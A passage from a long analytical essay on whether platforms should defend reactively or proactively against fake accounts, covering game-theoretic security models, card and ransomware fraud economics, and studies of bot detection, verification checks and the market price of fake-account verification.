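3. The defender sees which path the attacker took and learns the attack surface of each step on it.
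4. The attacker pays the costs and collects the rewards.

The defender starts with no knowledge of the graph and never learns what the rewards are. After each attack, they calculate a weight for every step that attackers have used so far:

weight = (1/*β*)^(*n*/*w*)

Here *n* is the number of attacks that have used the step, and *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the defender reacts. A smaller *β* means a stronger reaction. The defender then divides the budget among the steps in proportion to their weights.

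For example, suppose each route available to attackers is one step long and has an attack surface of 1, and the defender fixes *β* at 1/2. Each attack on a route then doubles the route's weight.

| Attacks so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Budget split, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | not yet seen | 100/0 |
| A, A, A | 8 | not yet seen | 100/0 |
| A, A, A, B | 8 | 2 | 80/20 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 8 | 4 | 67/33 |
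| A, A, A, B, B, B | 8 | 8 | 50/50 |

The first attack on B costs the attacker nothing, because the defender didn't know that B existed. A defender who only chased the latest attack would then move the whole budget to B and leave A undefended. The rule keeps 80% of the budget on A, because three of the four attacks used A. Barth and colleagues agree with critics of reactive security that chasing the latest attack is probably a poor strategy, but argue that the critics have mistaken it for the only reactive strategy.

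### How close the rule comes to a planned defence

The paper compares this rule with a proactive defender who knows the whole graph in advance, chooses the best possible division of the budget, and then has to keep it. Its main theorem states that the attacker's average profit against the rule approaches their average profit against the best fixed defence. With *N* steps in the graph and *T* rounds, the first average exceeds the second by at most

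*B* √(ln *N* / 2*T*) + *B* (ln *N* + *m*) / *T*

where *m* is the average of 1/*w* over all the steps. With ten routes of attack surface 1, the bound is about 0.14 of the budget after 100 rounds and 0.011 after 10,000.

The bound holds for every sequence of attacks, including one chosen by an attacker who knows exactly how the rule works. It compares the rule with the fixed defence on the same sequence. An attacker who could adapt to the fixed defence would do at least as well against that defence, so the comparison would be no less favourable to the rule.

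The defender also loses little by not knowing the routes in advance. In the example with ten routes, this adds at most one round's budget to the total gap over the whole game. The bound depends on the number of routes mainly through its logarithm, so with 1,000 routes instead of ten, the gap after 10,000 rounds would be at most 0.019 of the budget rather than 0.011.

The theorem requires *β* to move gradually towards 1 as the rounds go by, so it doesn't apply to a defender who keeps *β* at 1/2. As *β* rises, the defender reacts less to each attack. With ten known routes, each attack multiplies a route's weight by about 1.21 after 100 rounds, and by only 1.02 after 10,000.

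How much a gap of 0.14 matters depends on the attacker. If every attack uses the same route, the best fixed defence puts the whole budget there and makes each attack cost *B*, so the rule makes attacks cost at least 0.86*B* on average over 100 rounds. If the attacker spreads the attacks evenly over all ten routes, even the best fixed defence makes them cost only 0.1*B* on average. The rule could fall short of that by up to 0.14*B*, so the theorem guarantees nothing after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it guarantees an average cost of about 0.089*B*.

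A second theorem shows that the attacker's return on attack also approaches its level under the best fixed defence, but this guarantee takes much longer to apply. For ten routes that each have an attack surface of 1, the paper's formula guarantees a return within 10% of that level only after about 2.4 million rounds. This is the worst case, and the rule may well get that close much sooner.

No reactive rule could do fundamentally better in the worst case. Barth and colleagues prove this with an attacker who flips a coin each round to choose between two equally rewarding routes. Past attacks don't help predict the next one, so any defender who has to learn can expect to impose a cost of only *B*/2 per round on attackers. But in 100 flips, one route will typically come up about 54 times, and a defender who knew in advance which one could put the whole budget there and impose a slightly higher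 cost.

### When reaction does better

The best fixed defence is a demanding standard in one way, because a real planner would not have full information. Barth and colleagues describe several situations in which a defender who learns does better than a planner who misjudges the attacker.

The simplest argument for learning from attacks is that the planner doesn't know what attackers want. Suppose there are ten equally defensible targets and only one is worth anything to an attacker. A planner who can't tell which has little choice but to spread the budget evenly. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be against a planner who knew. A defender who follows the reactive rule sees the attacks arrive at one target and moves the budget there, without needing to know why attackers prefer it.

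A planner can also misjudge how attackers weigh gains against costs. Suppose one target is worth 1, another is worth 10, and the defender has a budget of 9. If the attacker wants the largest profit, the best plan is to spend all 9 on the second target, so that attacking either one yields a profit of 1. But an attacker who wants the highest return on attack would choose the first target, because it costs nothing to attack and the return is therefore infinite. A defender who learns from attacks uses the same rule against both kinds of attacker.

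Real attackers also sometimes miss the best attack. Barth and colleagues give the example of a software company that discovers five equally severe flaws in its product. A proactive defender would give each the same attention. If attackers know about only one, a defender who has watched the attacks can fix that one first. In general, a reactive defender doesn't spend resources on attacks that never happen.

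Anyone who trains a detector on simulated attacks risks preparing for attacks that never happen. If no operator ever builds bots like GenBot's, for example, the work on detecting them is wasted. A defender who waited for real attacks would have known which bots to study.

Supporters of proactive design accept the result, within limits. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) recommends anticipating attackers, but acknowledges in a footnote that reactive approaches can compete with proactive security "in certain abstract models". Benjamin Rubinstein co-wrote both this paper and the 2009 one.

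### What the result depends on

Barth and colleagues name two conditions under which reaction can match planning, and assume a third.

- **No single attack is catastrophic.** The defender has to survive the attacks they learn from. The paper's example of a tolerable loss is a theft of card numbers that a business regrets but survives.
- **The budget moves freely.** The defender can shift money or staff from one weakness to another without a penalty. The model also charges nothing for the work of analysing each attack and deciding what to move.
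- **The defender sees the attacks.** Each round ends with the defender learning exactly which path the attacker took. An attack that nobody notices teaches the defender nothing.

The comparison with a fixed defence also matters a great deal when attackers change tactics. Suppose attackers use route A for 100 rounds and then switch to route B for another 100. Any fixed split of the whole budget *B* between the two routes makes them pay 100*B* in total. The rule with *β* fixed at 1/2 does almost as well. It makes them pay nearly the full budget in almost every round on A, but next to nothing on B, because B's weight takes 100 attacks to catch up. The rule matches the best fixed defence here only because that defence is itself poor, making attackers pay half of the 200*B* they would have paid if the defender had moved the whole budget from A to B at the halfway point.

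Barth and colleagues partly address this problem. They report that their results stay much the same if the proactive defender can revise the plan a fixed number of times, though they omit the proof for lack of space. That would cover a proactive defender who foresees one or two big changes of tactic, but not one who keeps up with attackers who change tactics every few weeks for as long as the game lasts.

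The paper's practical advice also differs from the rule it analyses. Managers are advised to consider all past attacks but discount older ones exponentially, while the rule gives every attack the same weight. Under the rule, the sequence B, A, A, A therefore leads to the same 80/20 split as A, A, A, B. The advice seems better suited to attackers who move on for good, but the theorems as stated are about the rule.

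Finally, the model measures success by the attacker's profit, not by the harm to victims. The attacker collects the same rewards under either defence, and only the costs differ. If higher costs make attackers give up, victims benefit, but the model doesn't include that decision. Image spam may be a case where attackers did give up, though Biggio and colleagues write that the cause of its decline is debatable. Defences built in response may have played a role, but images also took spammers more time to make and more bandwidth to send.

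### Waiting for the weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) make a different case for reaction, in which defenders can block an attack completely but don't know which attacks to worry about. In their model, called the iterated weakest link, a defender protects a valuable asset against a list of threats and can buy a defence against each one at a known price. The defender can only estimate how much each attack would cost the attacker, who knows these costs exactly. Each round, the attacker carries out the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, provided it is profitable. The defender sees this attack and can then block it.

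In the main example, the asset is worth $1 million, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each one after that to cost $1,000 more. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the eleven cheapest attacks would at least break even, and the twelfth would lose money. A defender with perfect estimates would therefore block those eleven threats and never suffer an attack.

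Böhme and Moore then add random errors, of typical size *σ*, to the defender's estimates. They compare a static defender, who must buy all defences at the start, with a dynamic one, who can buy more after each round.

| | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 4 | *σ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static: defences bought at the start** | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
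| **Dynamic: defences bought at the start** | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty (*σ* = 1), the static defender buys one more defence than before as insurance against errors. The dynamic defender buys only nine defences and lets attackers reveal which others are needed. Attacks then occur in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. Some breaches in the news may therefore result from a sensible strategy rather than negligence.

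If an undefended asset would be attacked every round, the static defender spends roughly $18,600 per round on average and loses $600 to attacks, while the dynamic defender spends roughly $15,400 and loses $1,500. The gain therefore comes from waiting, which saves about $3,200 in spending and adds about $900 in losses.

When uncertainty is high (*σ* = 4 and above), the static defender knows so little about which threats matter that buying any defences isn't worthwhile, and attacks succeed every round. The dynamic defender still buys seven defences at the start when *σ* = 4, and three when *σ* = 8. Early investment is worthwhile for this defender because it can correct mistakes later. The model therefore supports blocking the most likely attacks in advance and waiting to see whether the others need blocking. It doesn't support pure reaction at any level of uncertainty in the table.

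Böhme and Moore found that a dynamic defender facing moderate uncertainty should buy more defences in advance when those defences require a large initial outlay.

### Card fraud in Britain

Böhme and Moore's main real-world example is payment-card fraud in Britain. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, they correctly predicted that fraud in shops would fall and that criminals would get less out of lost and stolen cards in Britain. But they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would adapt. Fraudsters continued to clone British cards and used them at cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protection. "Card-not-present" fraud, in which someone uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers devices that checked a PIN for online payments too.

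The example illustrates the model: the banks fixed the weakest link, the fraudsters found the next one, and the banks started to fix that. It also shows how hard forecasting is even for defenders who know their system well, since the banks correctly predicted the direction of some changes but misjudged the speed and size of others.

It is less clear that reaction worked. Card-not-present fraud remains the main type of card fraud in Britain, according to the consumer organisation Which?, and reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, with losses of £423.5 million. Further checks, such as one-time passcodes, deterred fraudsters only briefly. Banks say criminals now trick many customers into handing over the codes. Some of the rise may reflect more online shopping, but card-not-present payments are still vulnerable after two decades of fixes.

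Fraud has also moved away from the banks' systems. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers scams in which criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. In 2025, losses from fake invoices and from criminals impersonating banks, the police or company bosses fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams, which often start online, reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to the industry's investment in prevention and to public education. The report doesn't show that the same criminals moved from one kind of scam to the other.

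### Costs that fall on other people

The main objection to these economic arguments is that they count only the defender's own costs. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model finds the best strategy for a defender who ignores the harm an attack does to others, and that governments may need to step in when this strategy leads to too little security.

In their example, at moderate uncertainty, waiting leaves the defender about $2,300 per round better off but exposes them to an attack in an extra 3.7% of rounds. If each attack also costs other people more than about $62,000, or two and a half times what it costs the defender, waiting makes society as a whole worse off, even though the defender's return on security spending would still be 52.8%.

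Malicious accounts on social platforms probably do more harm to others than to the platform. If a user pays a fake charity or falls for a false investment offer, the user loses the money, and sometimes the user's bank does. UK Finance reports that 66% of the scams in which British victims send money themselves begin online. In the first year of British reimbursement rules, banks reimbursed 88% of eligible losses, while platforms had no duty to reimburse anyone. UK Finance has an obvious interest in making technology companies share these losses, but the mismatch between where scams begin and who reimburses victims is real. A platform that compares the cost of a new defence only with its own losses will wait longer to adopt it than its users would want.

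Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, studied a related problem, the harm that poorly protected organisations do to well-protected ones. They simulated an economy of 5,000 organisations, 200 insurers and 50 gangs that use ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. In each round, every organisation invested in security, bought insurance or did nothing, depending on which had the lowest expected cost. Spending about 1% of its resources on security gave an organisation a 28% chance of stopping an attack, and further spending had diminishing returns.

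When investment was voluntary, most organisations did nothing in most rounds. Their average chance of stopping an attack soon dropped from 28% to almost zero. The gangs took about $17 trillion in ransoms, and the organisations eventually lost everything in all 100 runs of the simulation.

The researchers then made every organisation spend a minimum share of its resources on security each round.

- With a minimum of 1%, the organisations still lost everything, but they spent most of it on security. The gangs survived for about 700 rounds by attacking poor and weakly defended targets. By then, even the strongest organisations had used up their wealth on defence.
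- With a minimum of 2%, the average chance of stopping an attack rose above 70% within about ten rounds. The gangs hadn't yet had time to grow rich, and soon couldn't afford to attack anyone. The organisations kept a sizeable part of their wealth, and spent less on security in total than with a minimum of 1%.
- Minimums of 3% to 5% also ended the attacks, but the organisations spent more than they needed to.

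Gangs in the simulation used the money they took from weak targets to attack strong ones. An organisation that waited therefore helped fund later attacks on others, and had no reason to take this into account. The same could happen with malicious accounts if an operator makes money on a platform that reacts slowly and spends it on better tools to use elsewhere.

The simulation is a long way from reality, as its designers say. In the main version, money changes hands but nobody earns any. When the designers let the organisations' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, the organisations thrived with almost no security. The results were so sensitive to this growth rate that the designers drew no strong conclusions from that version. The 2% figure is therefore not a useful target for any real organisation.

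The simulated organisations were also short-sighted. Each looked only at its expected losses in the coming round, and estimated the danger from the share of organisations that had paid a ransom in the round before, although the paper calls these choices "perfect play". This is much closer to chasing the latest attack than to Barth and colleagues' rule, so some of the disaster may come from poor reaction rather than a lack of coordination. The successful policy made everyone spend more and sooner, without predicting anything. That is a reason not to delay investment, but it doesn't support trying to forecast attackers' next tactics.

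### From security budgets to account detection

A platform also has limited analyst time and computing power, and its users will put up with only so many identity checks. It has to divide these resources among defences against many possible tactics. According to the theory, a reasonable default is to put most of them into countering the tactics that attackers are using now and some into countering those they used before.

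If engineers retrain a detector only on the newest malicious accounts, it may stop catching the older kinds, and attackers can return to them, as the spammer did in Dalvi and colleagues' game. Training on the whole record, with more weight on recent attacks, would make it harder for attackers to reuse old methods.

The bound on the gap is harder to apply, partly because it depends on the length of a round. If a platform adjusts its defences once a day, 100 rounds take a little over three months and 10,000 take 27 years. A platform that adjusts them every hour completes 10,000 in about 14 months. The theorem is therefore more useful to platforms that can react quickly. But attackers change tactics over such periods, which makes a long game against a fixed opponent a less relevant comparison.

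Detectors also don't fit the assumption that every bit of spending makes attacks a bit more expensive. Barth and colleagues chose this assumption to describe a manager's view of a large organisation, and grant that a single repair works more like a step. A detector works like a step too. If a malicious account is worth 5 to its owner, raising the cost of altering a signal from 1 to 4 cuts the owner's profit but doesn't stop them from altering it. Gradually moving a budget towards countering a tactic might achieve very little until the cost passes 5.

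How freely a platform can move its budget depends on what it needs to build. Retraining an existing model on new examples is fairly cheap. A new kind of tactic may require new signals, software and specialists, as the move to image spam did for email filters. Böhme and Moore's finding about initial outlays suggests that platforms should prepare for such tactics earlier, at least when they have a fair idea of what the tactics will be.

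Seeing the attacks may be the hardest requirement for defenders to meet, because an account that fools both the detector and its victims leaves the platform little to learn from. Other organisations sometimes know about attacks the platform missed. Banks, for example, hear from victims after the money has gone and can tell the platform. UK Finance and a major platform tested whether shared intelligence would improve the screening of adverts, and UK Finance reports that it increased the detection of fraudulent ones by 30%.

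Reaction is also more attractive against account fraud because fraudsters, unlike the attacker in the weakest-link model, need methods that are profitable on a large scale. Almost everyone has some weak point, yet most internet users come to no harm in a typical year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, argues that this is because an attacker who targets millions of people needs a method that is profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth. Someone who runs half a million accounts faces the same constraint. A platform can therefore leave many theoretical weaknesses alone and concentrate on the few that attackers exploit on a large scale, which it can usually identify only by watching attacks.

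That reasoning is weaker for attackers who don't need scale. A spam network does a little harm every day, so a platform can use what it learns from early attacks to protect many more people later. But a covert influence campaign timed for the last days before an election may need to work only once. Barth and colleagues accept that reaction is a poor defence against a catastrophic attack, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned.

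## The case for signals and costs that attackers cannot easily change

Reactive and proactive defenders both need to know attackers' tactics, whether after an attack or before it. A third approach, which depends less on this knowledge, is to rely on signals that are expensive to fake and add checks that make each account expensive to set up. If every way of making a malicious account look legitimate costs more than the account will earn, it matters little which way an attacker chooses. Such signals should last for the same reason that owners in the game altered signal A but left signal B alone.

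The approach still requires predicting attackers' costs, though not their tactics, and these predictions can also be wrong. For example, convincing text used to take a person time to write, but language models now produce it for almost nothing.

### Judging an account by its neighbours

The largest published test comes from Facebook. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector, DEC, that covered every active account on the platform. Its designers observed that an owner controls how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. DEC's signals therefore summarise the accounts, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses connected to an account, and often whatever is connected to those.

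Suppose an account has four friends, whose accounts are 5, 6, 6 and 7 days old. The average age is 6 days, which suggests that someone created them as a batch. If a person with a five-year-old account then accepts a friend request, the average jumps to about a year. But the 75th percentile stays at 7 days, because four of the five friends' accounts are still no more than a week old. DEC uses percentiles, the minimum, the maximum and the variance as well as the average, and an operator would have to replace most of the account's friends to change them all. Applying summaries like these to many kinds of connection gives DEC more than 20,000 signals per account. To save computing power, it samples at most 50 neighbours for each signal.

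Xu and colleagues used none of the account's own properties. One such property, whether the account had posted a link, had dominated an experimental spam detector, which flagged almost everyone who posted links. Attackers could also have evaded that detector by putting their links in pictures, as email spammers had done with their text.

A model with 20,000 signals needs a great many labelled examples, and human reviewers are slow and expensive. Facebook therefore trained DEC in two stages:

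1. It trained a neural network on rough labels. About 32 million accounts counted as malicious because users had reported them, simple rules had caught them or they matched a known attack. Another 260 million, sampled from the remaining active accounts, counted as legitimate. In a manual check of the rough labels, 90% to 95% proved correct. As the network learned to recognise fake, hijacked, spam and scam accounts, it condensed the 20,000 signals into 32 numbers.
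2. It trained a set of decision trees on those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled.

The researchers tested DEC on 30,000 malicious and 30,000 legitimate accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. At a precision of 0.95, DEC caught 50% of the malicious accounts, compared with 22% for a version that skipped the second stage and was trained only on the rough labels. A conventional detector that used about 100 signals from each account's own behaviour never reached 0.95. Malicious accounts make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of this test, which makes high precision harder to achieve. But when reviewers checked a sample of the accounts that DEC flagged in normal use, its precision stayed at 0.97 or above for a month.

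### How Facebook measured the effect

Reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day that month. On average, 3.8% were malicious despite all of Facebook's defences. The researchers then added the accounts that only DEC had caught, and estimated that the share would otherwise have been 5.2%. The reduction is

(5.2 − 3.8) / 5.2 = 0.27

DEC therefore removed about 27% of the malicious accounts that got past other systems, and missed the rest.

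This estimate assumes that operators would have created the same number of accounts without DEC. The 5.2% is too high if operators replaced some of the accounts DEC removed, and too low if DEC discouraged some operators from creating accounts. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising malicious accounts. Most of the Twitter users who judged social spambots in 2017 could not recognise them, though Facebook's reviewers were specialists who saw hundreds of signals for each account.

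The paper also reports no signs that attackers adapted to DEC. If they had been learning to evade it, the total share of malicious accounts would have risen or DEC's contribution would have shrunk, and neither happened during the month. Facebook had seen attackers adapt to earlier systems within hours, but had received no reports of them adapting to DEC since its launch.

A month without adaptation is impressive compared with a few hours, but it is weak evidence about the long run. Attackers who had learned to evade DEC before the month began would already be among the 3.8%, and the measurements would still look stable. Facebook also retrained DEC regularly, so some of its stability may come from reacting to attackers' changes. The researchers did not track a conventional detector over the same month, so it is unclear how much the neighbour signals contributed.

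By 2021, DEC had been running for more than two years and had led Facebook to act against hundreds of millions of accounts. It used 0.7% of the company's processing power, but the accounts it removed had been using more than that. There seems to be no public information on how well it has worked since, or on whether Meta still uses it.

DEC has little information about an account that has few connections or does very little. Xu and colleagues reply that such accounts also do less harm. That is true only while they stay quiet, and the dormant accounts Meta found in Pakistan were probably being held for sale.

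### Account history when text is cheap

A simpler version of the approach uses an account's own past. Katyal (June 2026) asked in *Account-history features for social bot detection* whether detectors could rely mainly on such signals now that language models can write a bot's posts. The study covered 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One detector used 24 signals from each account's profile and history, such as its followers and its posts per day since it opened. Another used 12 signals from the text of the account's biography and one post.

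Katyal compared the detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The history detector scored 0.977 and the text detector 0.830. A detector that used both sets of signals scored 0.981, so the text added very little to the history.

Katyal then used two methods to simulate bots with better writing. In the first, a program edited the bots' posts to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's posts, and fewer capital letters. In the second, a harsher test, Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from the human accounts. The table gives the AUC on the 30% of accounts held back for testing.

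| Detector | Original posts | Edited posts | Human text values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text signals | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| History signals | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The history detector's score could not have changed, because neither simulation altered anything it measures. The experiment shows that text signals are fragile, but it doesn't test whether history signals are hard to forge. Several are clearly easy to forge, since an operator can fill in a profile, pick a more natural name or follow more accounts in minutes. The data also date from 2017 and 2018, and no language model wrote any of the posts.

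The sample also made the task easier than it would be on a real platform, because celebrities are much easier to tell from bots than ordinary people are. Twitter's verified badge, which the company then gave mainly to public figures and organisations, appeared on 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the bots.

Katyal acknowledges that operators who patiently build up normal-looking activity will defeat signals based on age, and that others can buy old accounts. Bots in this sample were already nearly four years old on average, compared with 6.6 years for human accounts. For bought accounts, Katyal suggests looking for an abrupt change in behaviour, such as six years of quiet posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages.

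### Sudden changes in behaviour

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built on that idea. The detector turns an account's activity into a string of symbols, as the digital DNA method does, but also records pauses and whether each post contains links, pictures or hashtags. It cuts the string into segments, for example at every long pause, and measures how much each segment differs from the previous one or from all earlier activity.

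One of their measures uses file compression. Two similar segments compress well together, because the second repeats patterns from the first. If *C* is the size of a compressed string, the distance between segments *s* and *t* is

distance = [*C*(*s* and *t* together) − the smaller of *C*(*s*) and *C*(*t*)] / the larger of *C*(*s*) and *C*(*t*)

If two segments take up 40 and 50 bytes separately and 55 together, the distance is (55 − 40) / 50 = 0.3. If they take up 90 bytes together, they have nothing in common and the distance is 1. The detector's 20 signals describe how an account's distances are spread between 0 and 1.

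Human accounts mostly changed a little from one segment to the next. Bots varied more: some hardly changed at all, which suggests automation, and others changed drastically. The researchers tested the method on three kinds of account:

- **Bots in general.** On 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts, the method reached an F1 of 0.86. Botometer, a later version of BotOrNot, reached 0.92.
- **Covert influence campaigns.** Across 32 campaigns, the average F1 was 0.88. The best of three existing methods for finding coordinated accounts reached 0.76.
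- **Bots that write with ChatGPT.** On a network of 1,140 such bots, the method reached 0.94, but two of the existing methods, which look for shared reposts and synchronised activity, reached 0.99.

The ChatGPT bots are useful evidence because Katyal knew of no public, labelled collection of bots that write with language models. These bots could vary their wording freely, but they still had to repost the same material at similar times to serve their operator.

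The results for influence campaigns need more caution. The researchers tested each account with a model trained on labelled accounts from the same data, and found that patterns of change differ between campaigns. A platform facing a new campaign has no such labels, so in practice this method would be partly reactive.

The study also did not directly test whether sudden change identifies sold or repurposed accounts. The researchers suggest repurposing as one possible reason for drastic changes, but their signals came from accounts labelled as bots or campaign members, not from accounts with a known date of sale. Real people also change their habits when they move, change jobs or get caught up in an election. Still, it is reasonable to argue that this signal is hard to forge, because a buyer who wants to avoid a sudden change has to keep up the old owner's habits, and an account that keeps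 posting about gardening is of little use for selling cryptocurrency.

### Checks that make accounts more expensive

A platform can also raise the cost of an account directly, with checks such as phone confirmation. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* that Facebook can challenge many accounts that it could not safely remove, because a real person wrongly flagged by a detector can pass the check and carry on.

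Attackers learn to pass Facebook's checks, so Facebook keeps changing them and needs to know whether each change helps. The share of accounts that pass doesn't show this, because it includes both real and fake accounts. Suppose 450 of 1,000 suspected accounts pass the old version of a check, 300 of them real, and 550 pass the new version, 320 of them real. The new version lets in 20 more real people and 80 more fakes, though its higher pass rate makes it look friendlier to users.

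Facebook's solution was to judge accounts by what they did afterwards:

1. It randomly assigned suspected accounts to the old or new version of the check.
2. It waited while the accounts that had passed went back to using the platform.
3. A model labelled each of them as probably real, probably fake or too inactive to tell, based on signals such as logins and time spent reading posts.
4. If the new version looked better, human reviewers labelled a sample before launch.

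In November 2018, the model's labels for fake accounts had a precision of 73% and a recall of 61%. These figures would be poor for a detector that removes accounts, but they are good enough to compare two large groups. Over more than 120 experiments, the method cut human labelling by about 70%.

After launching a change, Facebook withheld it from a small share of accounts and kept comparing the two groups. These longer comparisons revealed three cases in which attackers had adapted to a new check. Short trials can miss this because, as Xu and colleagues point out, attackers have no incentive to adapt to a defence that affects only a few of their accounts.

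Between July and September 2018, the precision of an earlier version of Kozlov and colleagues' model fell from 66% to 42% for fake accounts, as more of the accounts that passed the checks then did too little for reviewers to judge. The researchers suspected that attackers were letting accounts "sleep" in response to better detection. If so, the delay slowed the attackers down but also gave them older accounts.

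In October 2026, X introduced a liveness check, a newer kind of check that tests whether a person is present. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X asks the owner of a suspected bot to send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead. The check doesn't show whether the same person has already passed it for many other accounts.

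### What a fake account costs

Passing a phone check has a visible market price. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers sell access to the text-message codes that platforms send to new users. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. The study behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

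| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. But on most platforms these rules do little to protect a country's own users, because an operator can register an account with a cheap foreign number and use it anywhere. Verifying an X or Instagram account cost $0.10 on average worldwide, compared with $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. WhatsApp and Telegram perhaps cost more partly because their users can see which country a number comes from, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

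Prices also respond to demand, so they are an imperfect measure of how strong a platform's checks are. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp.

A verification is worth buying only if the account earns back its cost. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* cites earlier research showing that €10, then just over $10, bought 200 fake comments, so one comment sold for about $0.05. The number of comments an account must post to break even is then

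cost of one attempt / (share of attempts that work × $0.05)

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with numbers from one large vendor and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference arose because platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers. Checking identity documents could raise attackers' costs much further, though *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete fake identities able to pass such checks sell for as little as $200.

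The table applies these figures to an operator whose accounts each post 20 paid comments a day. It assumes that the operator pays for failed attempts and has no other expenses.

| What the operator buys | Cost per working account | Comments to break even | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| US number, 90% of attempts work | $0.29 | 6 | 0.3 |
| US number, 21% of attempts work | $1.24 | 25 | 1.2 |
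| Japanese number, 90% of attempts work | $5.48 | 110 | 5.5 |
| A fake identity for each account | $200 | 4,000 | 200 |

An account earns $2 if the platform removes it after two days. The operator makes money with American numbers, even at the lower success rate, but loses about $3.50 on every account with a Japanese number. Raising the cost of accounts therefore makes a slow detector more useful, because a platform that still takes two days to find these accounts could put the operator out of business.

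The same costs would matter little to a fraudster. The $500 sent by one victim would buy about 1,700 accounts with American numbers, or 91 with Japanese ones. A covert influence campaign may not need to earn anything, and 500 accounts with Japanese numbers would cost it only about $2,700. Expensive verification should deter sellers of cheap likes and comments much more than it deters fraudsters or governments.

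Real operators have other expenses, such as phones, internet connections and staff. They can rent some of these too. *Скам как стартап по подписке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a ready-made cloud service for running scams from a farm of phones, which costs $3,000 a month. That would add $3 a month per account for an operator with 1,000 accounts, but only $0.30 for one with 10,000.

### Hijacked accounts and paid people

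Someone who hijacks an account with a stolen password also gets its age, friends and verified phone number. This is a serious problem for every signal that measures an account's past. DEC's rough training data included about 780,000 hijacked accounts, but the DEC paper reports no separate results for them, so it is unclear how well neighbour signals work against hijacking.

Changes in behaviour are more promising for detecting hijacked accounts, because the hijacker usually wants the account to do something new. A platform can also check that the original owner is still in control. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that the company may ask for a video selfie when it suspects a hijacking, and can compare it with the account's photos if the user agrees. A hijacker would find this check harder to pass than a text-message code, but it can't help an owner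 whose profile has no pictures of their face.

Attackers can also pay people to pass checks. If a worker earns $3 an hour and spends two minutes on a liveness check, each account costs $0.10, the same as a British phone verification. The check becomes expensive only if the platform limits how often one person or device can pass it. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* describes a limit on how many verifications one device can be used for. Phone farms can get around device limits, but the operator has to pay for the extra phones.

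Other sellers pass the check first and sell the account afterwards. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells TikTok accounts already verified under China's real-name rules, and another that sells trusted Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300. Platforms can make these accounts less valuable by repeating the check when an account starts to behave suspiciously, as X does. If the platform can tell whether the same person is taking the check again, the buyer would need help from whoever passed it originally.

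### Privacy and excluded users

Recognising that the same person has opened several accounts usually requires keeping data about people's faces. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* says that the company deletes the numerical description of a user's face as soon as it has compared the selfie with the profile photos. Deletion protects users if someone later breaks into Meta's systems, but it also means that Meta can't use those descriptions to detect one person opening hundreds of accounts. A platform that wants to limit accounts per person has to give up some of this protection or find another way to recognise repeat visitors.

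Neighbour signals raise a different privacy problem, because the detector examines information about hundreds of other people to judge one account. Innocent users may also look suspicious because of the accounts they are connected to. Xu and colleagues considered an attacker who connects many malicious accounts to a victim so that DEC flags the victim. They argue that this is difficult because the victim would have to accept many of the attacker's friend requests. They also argue that anyone DEC flags can complete a check or ask for human review.

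A user who wants privacy can easily look like an attacker. ChinaTechNews' *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) reports that thousands of Britons use temporary phone numbers to keep their own numbers private when they shop or date online. A platform that blocks every rented number blocks these people too. A fairer policy would treat a rented number as one signal among several and give its user another way to pass verification.

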